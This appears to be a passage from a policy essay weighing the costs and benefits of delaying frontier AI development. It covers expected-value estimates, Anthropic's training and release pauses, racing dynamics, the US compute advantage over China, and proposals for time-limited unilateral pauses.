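About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths (an invented figure), delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save the same number on average. By this rough calculation, someone who thinks a year of safety work would lower the risk by a full percentage point should accept the delay, even without counting future generations, while someone who puts the entire risk below 0.075% should reject it. The calculation leaves out economic gains from AI, which count against delay, and takeovers that people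 survive, which count in favor of it.

The benefits argument is strongest against delays that don't make anyone safer. It is weaker against a cap on research, because today's models would stay in use and companies would have more compute to run them. But Anthropic's pause in releases holds back benefits directly, since customers can't use a model that stays inside the company.

The other main drawback of hedging is losing ground to careless developers, which is why Anthropic in February dropped its pledge to pause. A commenter under the LessWrong post on the training delay suggested that things might have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of being first, which makes the overall chance 70%. If a delay lowered its chance of being first to 40%, the overall chance would drop to 68%. The delay would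 improve the overall chance only if the extra safety work raised Anthropic's 80% above 85%.

But if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the resulting loss can hardly be ten points. If the loss is one point, safety work would have to raise the 80% by only about 0.4 points. Critics who think the delay achieves very little should therefore also think that it gives up little, and Amodei can't easily argue that six weeks is a great sacrifice if his company's research barely slows.

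Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic races to stay in front so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also induces them to race. Anthropic therefore helps create some of the danger it fears from falling behind.

A country that hedges by slowing AI development may lose less ground to its rivals than it seems. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times as much AI compute as China gives America a bigger advantage than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could slow down and still catch up. A steadier pace might not even lose time, because failed training runs,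 forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. This is a good argument for a national rule, provided export controls keep the compute gap open. It is weaker for a single company slowing down alone, because its nearest rivals are American and have plenty of chips.

A company acting alone could still limit what it risks. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which the company moves its capability researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. Irving warns that getting a company to promise this is harder than it sounds, because its leaders would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding. A fixed end date would make that easier. The company could announce that it will resume after 60 days unless at least one named rival has also stopped training, so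 its directors would know before agreeing how long it might have to pause alone.
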